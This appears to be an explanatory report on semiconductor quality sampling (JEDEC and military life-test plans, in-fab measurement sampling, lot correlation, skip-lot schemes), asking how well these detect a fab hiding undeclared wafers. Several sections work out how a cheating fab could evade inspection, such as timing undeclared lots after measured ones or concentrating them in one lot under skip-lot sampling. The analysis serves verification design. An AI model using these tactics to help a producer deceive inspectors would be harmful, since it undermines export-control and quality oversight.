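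In revision G of the JEDEC standard, published in 2009, the central test is a high-temperature operating life test. The manufacturer runs 77 devices from each of three lots at 125°C or more for 1,000 hours and allows no failures. The total of 231 devices is one more than JEDEC's table requires for an LTPD of 1%. Some other tests use smaller samples, such as three lots of 25 for high-temperature storage. The lots must not be consecutive, so that the sample captures some lot-to-lot variation.

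Testing 77 devices from one lot without a failure gives an LTPD of 2.9%, so the 1% figure applies only to the three lots combined, or to a process that behaves the same way in all of them. If one production lot in ten were seriously bad, there would be a 73% chance that none of the three lots tested was bad.

Reports of "0/231", meaning no failures in 231 devices, are common. ON Semiconductor, for example, reported this result on each of four stress tests after changing the lead frame thickness and mould design of a voltage regulator. The tests covered heat and humidity, storage, operating life and temperature cycling.

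Revision K of JEDEC's standard, published in 2018, offers smaller samples to manufacturers and customers who accept less confidence. If no devices fail, a sample of 231 shows a defect rate of at most 1.0% at 90% confidence. A sample of 90 shows the same limit at 60% confidence, and a sample of 45 shows a limit of 1.1% at 40% confidence. The 45-device test gives much weaker assurance than the 231-device test despite the similar limit, because a population with 1.1% bad devices would pass it about 60% of the time.

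The standard makes other concessions. A new product in a qualified family needs only one lot. A single, expensive component can qualify on a third of the usual sample. Manufacturers may also count data from related products, so three failures among 700 devices satisfy a requirement of none among 230. A failure does not count if its cause was unrelated to the test conditions. These are sensible ways to avoid repeating costly tests, and each relies on the manufacturer's judgement about which devices are alike or why one failed.

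### What surviving devices demonstrate

A life test that ends without failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. Chen (2023), in *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, worked out these limits for the military sample of 45 and the JEDEC sample of 231. Yuan Chen, who works at NASA's Langley Research Center, assumed a constant failure rate λ, so that a device survives for time t with probability e^(−λt). If n devices run for T hours each and none fails, the upper limit at 90% confidence is

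$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(0.10)}{nT}$$

With T = 1,000 hours, 45 devices give a limit of about 51 failures per million device-hours, and 231 give about 10. Up to 5% of the devices could therefore fail every thousand hours at the test temperature with the smaller sample, or 1% with the larger, which is the LTPD in other units. The 45 devices show only that 95% of the population would last 0.11 years at 125°C, the length of the test. The 231 devices extend that to 0.59 years.

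Most devices run cooler than this, so engineers convert test hours into hours of normal use. The conversion depends on how strongly heat speeds up the type of failure being tested, expressed as an activation energy. Chen assumed 0.3 electronvolts, which makes one hour at 125°C equivalent to about 6.5 hours at 55°C. On that basis, a test of 45 devices with no failures shows, at 90% confidence, that at least half the population would survive ten years at 55°C.

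Stronger claims need far more devices. Chen lists 501 to show that 90% would survive and 7,178 to show that 99% would. Chen's slides assume no failures in the test, but 501 matches the formula for one failure and 7,178 matches it for two. With no failures, the same method gives about 300 and 3,100.

A different activation energy changes the answer just as much. In an example in JEDEC's 2009 edition that uses 0.7 electronvolts, one test hour equals 78.6 hours at 55°C, so the thousand-hour test represents nine years of use. The number of devices required would then fall from 300 to about 25. JEDEC warns that the test does not necessarily demonstrate the lifetime that a particular use requires, and that manufacturers need separate wafer-level tests for wear-out. A constant failure rate cannot describe devices that all work for six years and then start to fail together.

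A sample of 231 devices also gives little information about defect rates in parts per million. Showing a rate of no more than 100 ppm at 90% confidence would take about 23,000 devices without a failure. NASA's comparison carries a note that the 231-device sample is "NOT sufficient or intended for process control or PPM evaluation". Manufacturers have to control such defects through the production process and by screening. According to Chen, makers of low-volume military parts rely on screening to separate good parts from bad ones, while high-volume commercial makers rely on large samples and continuous monitoring.

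### How a small hidden share gets through

Passing 45/0 gives 90% confidence that less than 5% of the lot is bad. In a lot of a thousand wafers, 5% is 50, so a fab that hid 20 would be well within the plan's tolerance. The next table applies the five standard plans to the running example, assuming that wafers are the items sampled and that the test never misses. The last column covers a cheat who needs only five wafers.

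| Plan | LTPD | Chance that 20 undeclared wafers pass | Chance that 5 undeclared wafers pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22/0 | 10% | 63.8% | 89.5% |
| 45/0 | 5% | 39.5% | 79.4% |
| 76/0 | 3% | 20.3% | 67.3% |
| 116/0 | 2% | 8.3% | 53.9% |
| 231/0 | 1% | 0.5% | 26.8% |

Against 20 wafers, 116/0 does quite well. Against five, it is close to a coin toss.

Protecting against smaller shares takes larger samples. Because n is roughly 2.3/p, cutting the LTPD to a quarter takes about four times the sample. The military table lists 116 devices for 2% and 461 for 0.5%. In a population of only 1,000 wafers, the hypergeometric formula reduces the 461 to 369, still more than a third of the wafers the fab declared. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the sample at any LTPD.

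The military plans also sample devices rather than wafers, which can help a cheat. If every wafer yields the same number of chips, 116 chips drawn at random from the whole output detect undeclared wafers about as well as 116 randomly drawn wafers. But suppose 20 of 1,000 wafers are undeclared and hold 60 large chips each, while the declared wafers hold 600 small chips each. The undeclared wafers are 2% of the wafers but only 0.2% of the chips, and a random sample of 116 chips would miss them all 79% of the time. An inspector looking for undeclared wafers should therefore sample by wafer.

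These figures all assume that the inspector samples the output in question, but qualification tests only lots that the manufacturer supplies, once for each product or change. According to NASA's comparison, manufacturers under AEC-Q100 then maintain quality through statistical process control. This is reasonable for an honest fab, because the process that made the three lots also makes the rest. But a fab could pass 231/0 in January and make 20 undeclared wafers in June without affecting the result.

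JEDEC requires requalification when a manufacturer changes the product or process in a way that could affect its form, fit, function, quality or reliability. But the manufacturer decides whether a change has occurred, and a fab that switched some of its wafers to an undeclared product would have no reason to report the change.

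## What chipmakers sample and test inside the fab

Qualification covers a few lots once. For everyday production, a fab relies on its own, far more frequent checks. A lot of 25 wafers goes through more than 700 steps over more than two months, according to *A Literature Review on Sampling Techniques in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Nduhura-Munga, Rodriguez-Verjan and colleagues, 2013). Along the way, the fab runs some tests on every wafer or chip and others only on a sample, which is often not random.

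### One lot from start to shipment

| Checkpoint | What the fab checks | How much of the lot |
|---|---|---|
| Tool sensors | Temperature, pressure and gas flow during a step | Every wafer, indirectly |
| In-line measurement | Line widths, film thickness, alignment between layers | A sample of lots, wafers and sites |
| Defect inspection | Particles, scratches, missing patterns | A sample of lots and wafers |
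| Wafer acceptance test | Electrical behaviour of test structures between the dies | Usually a few sites per wafer |
| Wafer probe | Function and performance of each die | Usually every die |
| Final test | Function and performance of each packaged chip | Usually every chip |
| Outgoing quality sample | The electrical tests again | A sample, usually with no failures allowed |

Anthony (2004) studied Intel's D2 fab in Santa Clara, California, for a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Analyzing Sampling Methodologies in Semiconductor Manufacturing*. In-line measurement and inspection made up about 30% of the steps and 39% of the production time for a typical D2 product in December 2003.

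Many of these checks follow lithography, in which a tool prints a pattern onto the wafer through a mask. At D2, a technician first checked the wafer under a lamp for gross faults, then under an optical microscope for smaller ones. An electron microscope measured the width of selected features, and a fourth check measured how well the new layer lined up with the one below. Other tools checked for particles and missing features.

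Robinson (2019), of the inspection-equipment maker KLA, lists four settings in a plan for in-line measurement: the percentage of lots measured, wafers per lot, fields per wafer and sites per field. A field is the area that the lithography tool prints in one exposure. Fabs measure only a sample because measuring everything would cost too much and take too long, a problem that *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) still describes. Engineers partly fill the gap with virtual metrology, which estimates properties such as film thickness from other production data. It can cover every wafer, but the data come from the fab's own tools.

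Researchers are also trying to reduce the number of points measured on each wafer. In *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis*, Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev (2026) trained a system that chooses each measurement point based on the earlier measurements and stops once its confidence is high enough. It cut measuring time by about 40% and classified defects with 98.4% accuracy.

The wafer acceptance test, also called parametric testing, follows the last process step. Probes touch small test structures in the strips between the dies, where a saw will later cut the wafer apart. They measure basic electrical properties such as the voltage at which a transistor switches on, the leakage current and the voltage at which an insulating layer breaks down. These structures are often the same for every product made on a process, so engineers can learn a lot about the process from the results but little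 about the chip.

At wafer probe, which Intel calls sort, a tester checks each die. The good dies go on to packaging, and Anthony writes that Intel tests every packaged microprocessor again before shipment. Some companies save money by testing only a sample at wafer probe. Nduhura-Munga and colleagues describe a Motorola method for identifying products suitable for this, and report that it cut wafer test costs by a factor of ten.

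The last sample is the outgoing quality sample, such as the 116 devices with no failures allowed in group A of the military specification. If the manufacturer has already tested every chip, outgoing sampling mainly catches mistakes in testing and handling.

### How a fab chooses which lots to measure

The simplest method is to sample at a fixed rate. If the fab measures one lot in five, no more than five lots go through a tool between checks. Nduhura-Munga and colleagues call this static sampling and say that most fabs used it in the 1990s. Static sampling works less well in a fab that runs many products on many tools. *Industrial Implementation of a Dynamic Sampling Algorithm in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Nduhura Munga, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which a fab marks every second lot for inspection. By chance, all the marked lots go through one of two identical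 tools, so the fab checks that tool too often and never checks the other.

Under adaptive sampling, the sampling rate depends on results. Intel's version in 2004 was a form of skip-lot sampling, which measures one lot, skips s lots, and measures the next. The starting value of s depended on how comfortably the process stayed within its limits. A fairly capable process typically had a skip of four, so 20% of lots were measured. Each good result raised s, up to a maximum. A bad result ended skipping until a set number of lots had passed. The system also forced a measurement when too many lots had gone through a tool or too many hours had gone by since the last measurement.

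Anthony points out that this selection is not random, so it can miss a fault that recurs at regular intervals. A cheat who knows the skip rate can also evade it.

The thesis began as an attempt to find out why D2 was measuring more wafers than intended. Anthony calculated what share of the wafers from each process step went through the measurement step that followed, then compared these rates with those in the sampling software. About 60% of the excess came from missing database entries, mostly whole production routes that nobody had entered. Another 25% came from correct entries that were switched off, and 15% from the way D2 set its skip rates. For one product, correcting the rates could have cut production time by 5.4%.

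In this case, missing entries led to too much measurement, which is the safe kind of error. But D2's standard report on measurement rates drew on the same database, so it left out the routes causing the problem. An outside inspector who relied on such a report would see only the routes that someone had entered. Anthony found the missing routes by counting wafers in a separate production database.

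The newest family of methods is dynamic sampling, in which the fab sets no rate in advance and decides whether to measure a lot when it reaches the inspection queue. Fabs usually judge urgency by the number of wafers at risk, meaning those a tool has processed since its last check. Suppose tool A has processed 50 wafers since its last check and tool B has processed 450, and the fab allows each tool 500 between checks. Measuring a lot from tool B is more useful, because a good result clears far more wafers.

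Nduhura Munga and colleagues installed such a system at STMicroelectronics' fab in Crolles, France, which ran more than 200 products at once. When a lot arrives, the algorithm evaluates swapping it for one of the lots already waiting. For each possible queue, it divides the number of wafers that would still be at risk on each tool after inspection by that tool's limit, then combines the ratios into a score. It keeps the queue with the lowest score.

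In a simulation on three months of the fab's records, the algorithm measured 10% fewer lots than the fab had, yet cut the average maximum number of wafers at risk by 61%. The first stage of production use then showed that the fab could drop more than 30% of its lot inspections without increasing the risk. One drawback was that engineers found it harder to trace a fault to its source, because they no longer had the same lots measured at every step.

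The 2013 review describes an Intel system that scored lots by risk and reduced excursions, in which a process drifts out of its limits, by 30% without more measurement. Evidence of such gains is thin, though. Only eight of the review's 27 papers on adaptive sampling reported industrial use, and none of the eight compared its method with other techniques. Companies also keep many of their results secret.

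Dynamic sampling is better for an honest fab than drawing lots at random, because it uses what the fab knows about its tools. It is a weak check for an inspector looking for hidden wafers, because the fab writes the rules and controls the data. The algorithm tends to skip a lot that has gone through recently checked tools, since measuring it would reveal little new about them. A fab could therefore run undeclared lots right after measured ones on the same tools and be fairly sure that they would skip inspection.

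### Bad wafers come in groups

The binomial formula assumes that each item is bad independently of the others. This is false in a fab even when everyone is honest, because faults have causes that many wafers share.

Some defect patterns appear within a single wafer. Paradiso and Wolcott (1977), in *QA Procedures for Complex Microcircuits*, a study for the US Air Force, inspected every circuit on five wafers from four manufacturers. Defects were concentrated around the edges, where handling tools gripped the wafer, and near the bottom of some wafers, where someone had scratched in the lot number. On other wafers, they lay near the centre or in bands.

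Faults can also affect particular wafers or whole lots. The trade magazine *Yield Management Solutions* (2006) describes gross errors that affect one wafer in a lot, every other wafer, or all of them. The alternating pattern appears when a tool has two chambers and one is faulty. Price, Rathert and Sutherland (2018), in *Process Watch*, show a single bad wafer that an older plan of five wafers per lot would have missed. A random sample of five from 25 would miss such a wafer 80% of the time. Carmakers' suppliers therefore put their chips through 1.5 to 2 times as many defect inspection steps as comparable consumer chips get. When they find an excursion, they quarantine the affected lots and inspect every wafer.

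Defects can also cluster in time. Price and Sutherland describe small drifts that can last for weeks and affect hundreds or thousands of lots. Price and his co-authors work for KLA, which sells inspection tools and so has an interest in the problem, but independent data show the same kind of clustering. In *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025), Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues at IBM studied a burst of one defect type at a research fab in Albany, New York. About half of the 572 wafers in their data had the defect. They caution that the wafers may not be independent, because fabs process them in lots and batches.

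In-line measurement was also sparse in the Albany data. Each wafer had 23,498 possible measurements, but 94% of the values were missing because the fab measured only a sample. The team filled the gaps with values from wafers that had gone through many of the same steps in the same lot. This raised the share of bad wafers their model caught from 75% to 80%, which suggests that wafers from one lot resemble each other. A broader review, *An Overview of the Application of Modern Statistical Techniques in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), describes variation nested by tool, chamber, recipe, batch and wafer, and reports that defect counts often vary more than they would if faults were independent.

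Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is the correlation between two items from the same group, or equivalently the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2+\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}$$

If ρ is 0, two wafers from one lot are no more alike than any other two. If it is 1, every lot is entirely good or entirely bad. A sample of n items, taken m at a time from each group, then has an effective sample size of

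$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

This is the number of independent items that would estimate the share of bad ones equally well.

Suppose an engineer measures five wafers from each of nine lots, 45 in all, and the correlation ρ between wafers in the same lot is 0.5. The effective sample size is 45 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), so the 45 wafers are equivalent to 15 independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only nine. If 5% of lots are then bad, the chance that all nine sampled lots are good is 0.95 to the power 9, or 63%. With 45 independent wafers, each with a 5% chance of being bad, the chance that all are good would be 10%.

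The same correction applies to qualification. JEDEC's 231 devices come from three lots of 77, so even a ρ of 0.1 would make them equivalent to about 27 independent devices.

An honest fab can estimate ρ, the correlation between wafers in the same lot, from its records and take a larger sample to compensate, but a cheat can control ρ by choosing how to distribute undeclared wafers among lots. If a fab puts all 20 of its undeclared wafers into one of 40 lots, ρ is about 0.79, and an inspector who picks two lots and tests all 50 wafers has an effective sample of only about 2.5. If the fab instead puts one wafer in each of 20 lots, ρ is slightly negative, and the same inspection misses all the undeclared wafers 24% of the time, compared with 35.5% for 50 wafers drawn separately. If inspectors draw each wafer at random from the entire population, the fab's arrangement doesn't affect the odds of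 detection.

### An excursion at TSMC

In early 2019, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, had a clustered fault. One batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, contained an abnormally treated component that formed a foreign polymer. The polymer damaged wafers on the 12 and 16 nanometre lines at Fab 14B (TSMC, 2019).

TSMC noticed the problem only when the affected wafers fell below their normal yield, the share of chips that work. Its annual report dates the discovery to 19 January and records a loss of NT$3.4 billion, or roughly US$110 million. The company expected the incident to cut first-quarter revenue by about US$550 million, but planned to recover most of that in the second quarter by remaking the scrapped wafers. Its statement did not include the number of wafers affected. *TSMC's Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident*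 (Shilov, 2019) reports press estimates of 10,000 to 30,000, which would be 0.1% to 0.3% of the 10.1 million wafers that TSMC shipped that year.

One bad batch of chemical affected many of TSMC's lots at once, so checking more wafers from earlier lots would not have helped. In-line sampling failed to stop the damage early, and the problem was finally discovered because the chips did not work as well as they should. TSMC responded by strengthening its wafer inspection and tightening control of incoming materials.

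### A working chip can still be the wrong chip

Every check described so far compares a wafer with a specification, such as the correct line width, the voltage at which a transistor should switch on, or the answers the chip should give. The fab chooses the specification, and for an undeclared product it would use that product's own. A well-made undeclared wafer would therefore pass every check.

The fab would still measure an undeclared wafer, and could do so many times without anyone learning that it was undeclared. In the Albany data, about 6% of the possible measurements had values, which is still around 1,400 per wafer.

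The miss rates in the running example assume a test that can identify undeclared wafers. An ordinary quality test can't do this, so the chance of a miss is 100% even if all 1,000 wafers are tested.

Looking for defective wafers is therefore different from looking for undeclared ones, and a wafer can be either, both or neither. Yield figures do not distinguish the two, since a fab with excellent yield may be making undeclared chips. The 1% or 2% of chips that fail in an honest lot have no bearing on whether the lot is what the fab declared.

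Some measurements that fabs already make do carry information about identity, although nobody designed them for this purpose.

Each product has its own set of masks, so the pattern on a wafer is the most direct evidence of which product it is. Many inspection tools look for defects by comparing each die with its neighbours, but this would not reveal an undeclared product, because the neighbouring dies carry the same pattern. An inspector would have to compare the die with the declared design.

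The map a fab makes at wafer probe shows the size and number of the dies, so a wafer with 60 large dies is easy to tell from one with 600 small ones. This check takes almost no effort, but two products can have dies of the same size.

For a die to pass a test program, the probes must line up with its contact pads and the circuit must give the answers the program expects. If an inspector ran the declared product's program on an undeclared wafer, almost every die would fail, unless somebody had designed the undeclared chip to pass. The same equipment could therefore pass an undeclared wafer under its own program and expose it under the declared one.

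The number of lithography steps in a wafer's route shows roughly how many patterned layers it has. Anthony used Intel's databases to get the sequence of steps and the number of wafers that went through each. But products made on the same process can share a layer count, so the count is better for distinguishing processes than products.

Introducing a new product may also leave traces. Fabs measure new products more heavily, because faults are more likely, and cut back as production matures. A burst of measurement on a supposedly mature product would at least be worth asking about. All of this evidence is stored in the fab's own systems, so it is useful only if the records are genuine.

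Physically examining the chip avoids that dependence. In a teardown, a laboratory opens the package and studies the die under a microscope, often removing its layers one by one. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI accelerators and found an Ascend 910B processor made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). Huawei was under US sanctions, and TSMC said it had stopped supplying the company in September 2020.

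The chip seems to have reached Huawei through another customer. TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* relays a Reuters report that the Chinese chip designer Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that matched the one in the accelerator. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) reports that TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, which denied any connection with Huawei. If the Reuters account is right, TSMC's quality tests gave it no reason to flag these chips, because they worked and were what the customer had ordered.

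A teardown can also identify the process used to make a chip. When the research firm SemiAnalysis opened Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor in 2026, it found that the spacing of the finest metal lines was 32.5 nanometres, according to *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026). *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) reports that the analysis showed the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the chip on its N+3 process.

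A teardown destroys the chip and describes only that one. TechInsights found that TSMC had made a processor for a sanctioned company's product, but examining a single chip could not show how many others there were. Notebookcheck later reported that Huawei had obtained enough TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips. To estimate a number like that from teardowns, an inspector would need a random sample of chips from the whole output.

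## Skip-lot schemes and the value of a clean record

Teardowns are slow, so an inspector wants to examine as few lots as possible. Commercial buyers want the same when a supplier's lots have passed for months. Normal and reduced inspection still sample every lot. Under skip-lot sampling, the buyer accepts some lots untested because the lots before them were good. This reduces testing, but it relies on the untested lots resembling the tested ones, and a dishonest producer can make them different.

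### Dodge's plan

Perry (1990), in *Skip-Lot Sampling*, traces the method to Harold Dodge, who introduced it in 1955. Dodge had already proposed a similar scheme for single items coming off a production line. The best-known version for whole lots, SkSP-2, has two settings, a number i and a fraction f:

1. The inspector tests a sample from every lot, using an ordinary sampling plan, until i lots in a row have passed.
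2. The inspector then tests only a fraction f of the lots, chosen at random, and accepts the others untested.
3. When a tested lot fails, the inspector rejects it and goes back to testing every lot.

If P is the chance that a tested lot passes, the long-run share of lots that the scheme accepts is

$$P_a = \frac{fP + (1-f)P^i}{f + (1-f)P^i}$$

Seethalakshmi, Jayaraj and Kanagajothi, in *Optimization and Analysis of Skip-Lot Sampling Strategies Based on a Double-Sampling Framework*, use this formula with a two-stage sampling plan, but it works with any plan. It comes from the average length of the two phases. Getting i passes in a row takes (1 − Pⁱ) / (Pⁱ(1 − P)) lots on average. Skipping then lasts until a tested lot fails, which takes 1 / (f(1 − P)) lots. Combining the two gives the share of all lots that the inspector tests:

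$$F = \frac{f}{f + (1-f)P^i}$$

The scheme rejects a lot only if the inspector tests it and it fails, so the share accepted is 1 − F(1 − P), which simplifies to the first formula.

The table shows the formulas' results for a buyer who uses the 45/0 plan on each tested lot, with i = 10 and f = 1/5. The results assume large lots from a process that never changes.

| Share of bad items | Lots accepted if the buyer tests every lot | Lots accepted under SkSP-2 | Share of lots tested under SkSP-2 |
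|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 28% |
| 0.5% | 79.8% | 85.8% | 70% |
| 1% | 63.6% | 65.1% | 96% |
| 2% | 40.3% | 40.3% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 9.9% | 9.9% | almost 100% |

Skip-lot sampling saves the buyer nearly three-quarters of the testing on a good producer's lots. A producer whose process is always 5% defective has about a one in ten billion chance of passing the ten lots in a row needed to reach the skipping phase, so the buyer accepts only 10% of its lots, the same as without skipping.

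Because processes can change, Perry also judges SkSP-2 by its average run length, the average number of lots until the inspector notices a sudden shift in quality. If a good process breaks during the skipping phase and starts making 5% bad items, the first rejection comes after 5.6 lots on average, and the buyer will already have accepted 4.6 bad ones. With every lot tested, the first rejection would come after 1.1 lots. Seethalakshmi and colleagues also warn about sudden deterioration and recommend returning to ordinary sampling where it is likely.

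### Who may skip, and how often

The standards that followed Dodge's plan, which used only test results, also take the producer into account. In 1983 Liebesman and Saperstein proposed a programme with three states: lot-by-lot inspection, skip-lot inspection, and an interruption state in which a producer that has slipped can requalify for skipping. They based the rules for moving between states on how many lots it takes to qualify, how many lots the inspector tests before noticing a change, and how likely a producer is to return from interruption to skipping.

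The American Society for Quality (ASQ) built its S1 standard, *An attribute skip-lot sampling program* (2012), on this work. The standard is for use with the Z1.4 tables and adds one more concern, the supplier's management. It says that skipping requires "confidence in the supplier's capabilities and integrity". It also rules out isolated lots and says there should be reason to believe that the untested lots are of the same quality as the tested ones. No calculation in the scheme checks the supplier's integrity, so the buyer has to establish it some other way.

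ASQ strongly recommends against plans with an acceptance number of zero during skipping and interruption. One reason may be that a single stray defect would end the skipping. With 45/0 and a process that makes 0.5% bad items, it takes 42 lots on average to get ten passes in a row, and skipping then lasts only 25 lots. However, Seethalakshmi and colleagues cite research that favours zero-failure plans with SkSP-2 when tests are costly or destructive, as chip tests often are. The examples here use 45/0 because the industry uses it.

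ISO had a separate skip-lot standard, ISO 2859-3, whose 2005 edition lists the conditions a supplier and its product must meet to qualify. The supplier must keep a documented quality system that can detect and correct shifts in quality, must inspect every lot itself, and must not have undergone any change that might harm quality. The product must have a stable design and steady production, by default for six months with at least one lot a month. Its quality must have stayed at the AQL or better, and it cannot have been on tightened inspection during the qualification period.

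At least ten lots in a row must then pass, and the product must earn 50 points within 20 lots. Under the plan (80, 2), a lot earns five points if no item in the sample fails and three if one fails. If two fail, the buyer still accepts the lot, but the score goes back to zero. Ten lots with no failures in their samples are therefore enough to qualify. Under a plan that allows no failures, a passing lot earns only three points, so qualifying takes 17 lots. Once the product qualifies, the producer can have only one lot in two, three, four or five inspected. ISO noted that these procedures differ from Dodge's plans.

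Under the 2026 edition of the main standard, ISO 2859-1, buyers can move from normal or reduced inspection to skip-lot inspection. The final draft sets the skip-lot frequency at two lots in five, after ten lots in a row that meet the criteria. The published edition has clauses on qualifying and disqualifying producers and products, and its Annex C, on choosing lots at random, is binding.

A working version of S1 is DLA Troop Support's *Procedures for Alternative Skip-Lot End-Item Inspection Requirements for Government End-Item Verification Inspections* (2020). It governs how US government inspectors check military field rations, such as vanilla pound cake. A product qualifies after ten consecutive lots pass government inspection, provided the contractor's own results for those lots are statistically comparable with the government's. Inspectors then check one lot in four, and one in six after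 a year without a failure. If a lot is rejected, inspectors go back to checking every lot for the examination it failed. They can resume skipping once five lots in a row pass within the next ten.

The contractor loses its status if it fails to requalify in time, or if a product moves between skipping and interruption more than once in two months. A serious customer complaint, an unapproved departure from the quality plan or a failure to correct known problems can also end it. The contracting officer can stop the skipping at any time if it no longer serves the government.

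Both programmes prohibit skipping for some products or defects. ISO 2859-3 excludes any product with a critical class of nonconformity and any AQL below 0.025%. DLA Troop Support does not allow inspectors to skip internal pressure tests, or the seal examination for food in flexible pouches if that examination covers critical defects. A state worried about undeclared wafers would surely class them as critical, so under the industry's own rules an inspector looking for them should not skip lots.

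### How much the record predicts

The US Army requires a sample from every lot of ammunition. *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling* (Boarnet and Powell, 2025) examines whether a plant with a long record of making good small-calibre rounds could test fewer lots. The two researchers, from the military academy at West Point, simulated production whose quality changed in several ways and counted how many bad lots each inspection method accepted.

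The table gives their results for testing every lot and for SkSP-2 with i = 6 and f = 0.1. The last column, calculated from those results, shows how many bad lots would get through if the inspector skipped the same share of lots without looking at the record.

| How quality varied | Fall in testing under SkSP-2 | Bad lots accepted, every lot tested | Bad lots accepted, SkSP-2 | Bad lots accepted if skipping ignored the record |
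|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratically from lot to lot, with no trend | 70% | 30.3% | 79.6% | 79.0% |
| With a drift over time and some noise | 37% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 46.8% |
| In sudden jumps, steady in between | 60% | 2.3% | 5.1% | 60.7% |

When quality drifts, or jumps and then stays at its new level, a failed lot is a sign that the next lots will be bad too. An inspector who uses the record can therefore test far fewer lots and accept only a few more bad ones. When quality varies without a trend, a run of good lots doesn't help predict the next one, so SkSP-2 lets through as many bad lots as blind skipping would.

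Boarnet and Powell also designed a plan that sets a new chance of skipping for each lot. It estimates the share of bad rounds from past tests, and each new lot reduces the weight of older results by a fifth. Suppose the first lot tested has 40 passes and 10 failures and the second has 49 passes and one failure. The weighted record is then about 82 passes and 10 failures. After two skipped lots, it falls to about 52 and 6. The estimate becomes less certain the longer the inspector goes without testing, which raises the chance of a test. The buyer states how much risk it will accept, and the plan calculates how often the inspector can skip a lot.

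With a stated risk of 0.01, this plan accepted 2.8% of bad lots when quality jumped suddenly, about half as many as SkSP-2, and still cut testing by 48%. It did no good when quality varied without a trend, accepting 71% of bad lots, and 85% with a looser setting. Boarnet and Powell conclude that skipping is unacceptably risky when recent results do not predict future ones, and that buyers should avoid it if any increase in accepted bad lots could seriously harm the user.

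These are simulations, and the researchers suggest repeating them with historical test data. But the failure in the first row does not depend on the details of the simulation, because no method that works from past results can help if those results are unrelated to the next lot.

### Earning trust and then cheating

A cheat is worse than erratic production, because it can choose when to send the bad lots. Take the buyer from the first table, who uses 45/0 on tested lots and tests one lot in five once ten in a row have passed. A producer whose lots are always 5% bad gets 10% of them accepted. Suppose the producer instead sends perfect lots while the buyer is testing every lot, and 5% bad lots only during skipping. Each bad lot gets through if the buyer skips it, or if the buyer tests it and the sample happens to contain no bad items:

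$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.099 = 0.82$$

The same goods, under the same test, pass 82% of the time instead of 10%.

The producer can do this repeatedly, sending ten perfect lots after each rejection to earn skipping back. On average, it gets 4.6 bad lots through before the buyer catches one. In the long run, 29% of all its lots are accepted with 5% bad items. The buyer rejects only about 6% of its lots, roughly the rejection rate of an honest producer with a steady 0.3% of bad items, although the cheat's true average is 1.8%.

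The formal programmes would make this harder. Under the rations rules, a product that moved in and out of skipping more than once in two months would go back to lot-by-lot inspection and have to qualify again from the beginning. That matters much more to a supplier who plans to cheat for years than to someone who only needs to get one batch through. The producer also knows when it is safe to start, because under the rations programme the contractor applies for skipping and submits the supporting data.

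A fab that hides undeclared wafers can also build a clean record easily. For an ordinary supplier, ten clean lots are evidence of skill, because a manufacturer with a sloppy process cannot produce them at will. The cheating fab can make ten lots of the declared product whenever it likes, and it was probably going to make them anyway. In the running example, ten lots are only a quarter of the declared output.

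Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a fab intends to cheat as soon as skipping starts, and a 90% chance that it is honest. Both kinds of fab will pass every lot before skipping starts, so after ten clean lots, or a thousand, the inspector should still think the chance is 10%. A clean record is evidence against constant cheating, but skipping benefits a fab that waits to cheat.

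### Twenty wafers in one lot

Suppose that in the running example of 40 lots of 25 wafers, the fab's record has earned it a skip-lot rate at which only one lot in five is tested, and the inspector draws five wafers at random from each tested lot. The fab can put its 20 undeclared wafers in one lot or spread them out. The table gives the chance that all 20 escape, assuming the test never misses one.

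| Where the fab puts the 20 wafers | Inspector tests every lot (200 wafers) | Inspector tests one lot in five at random (40 wafers on average) |
|---|---|---|
| All in one lot | 0.002% | 80.0% |
| 10 in each of 2 lots | 0.3% | 65.8% |
| 5 in each of 4 lots | 0.7% | 54.3% |
| 2 in each of 10 lots | 1.0% | 46.7% |
| 1 in each of 20 lots | 1.2% | 44.2% |

If the inspector tests every lot, the fab's worst option is to put all 20 wafers in one lot. The wafers then escape detection only if the sample consists of exactly the five declared wafers in that lot, a chance of one in 53,130. Under skip-lot sampling, this becomes the fab's best option, and the wafers escape 80% of the time. It is probably also the most convenient, since a fab processes the wafers of a lot together.

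Testing the chosen lots more thoroughly would not help. Even if the inspector tested all 25 wafers in every chosen lot, the 20 would still escape 80% of the time, because the inspector has only a one-in-five chance of opening that lot. If the inspector tests a fraction f of lots, a fab that needs only one lot escapes with a probability of at least 1 − f, however thorough the tests are. At the rate in ISO's new edition, two lots in five, that minimum is 60%.

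Skipping does poorly partly because it concentrates the tests in fewer lots. Testing one wafer from a random position in each of the 40 lots would miss the 20 undeclared wafers at most 44.2% of the time, however the fab arranged them. Skipping tests about the same number of wafers and can miss them 80% of the time. It makes sense only if reaching a lot takes a lot of effort compared with testing a wafer from it, for example if someone has to travel to a warehouse or break a seal.

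### What the random choice protects

The best argument for skip-lot sampling is that when lots are chosen at random, any lot may be inspected. ISO describes the method as extending the random selection of items to the random selection of lots. A fab that hides 20 wafers in one lot faces a 20% chance that the inspector will pick that lot, and it can't know in advance whether this will happen. If it needs ten such lots, the chance that all of them escape inspection is 11%. If the consequences were severe, a 20% risk of exposure would deter some producers from even a single attempt.

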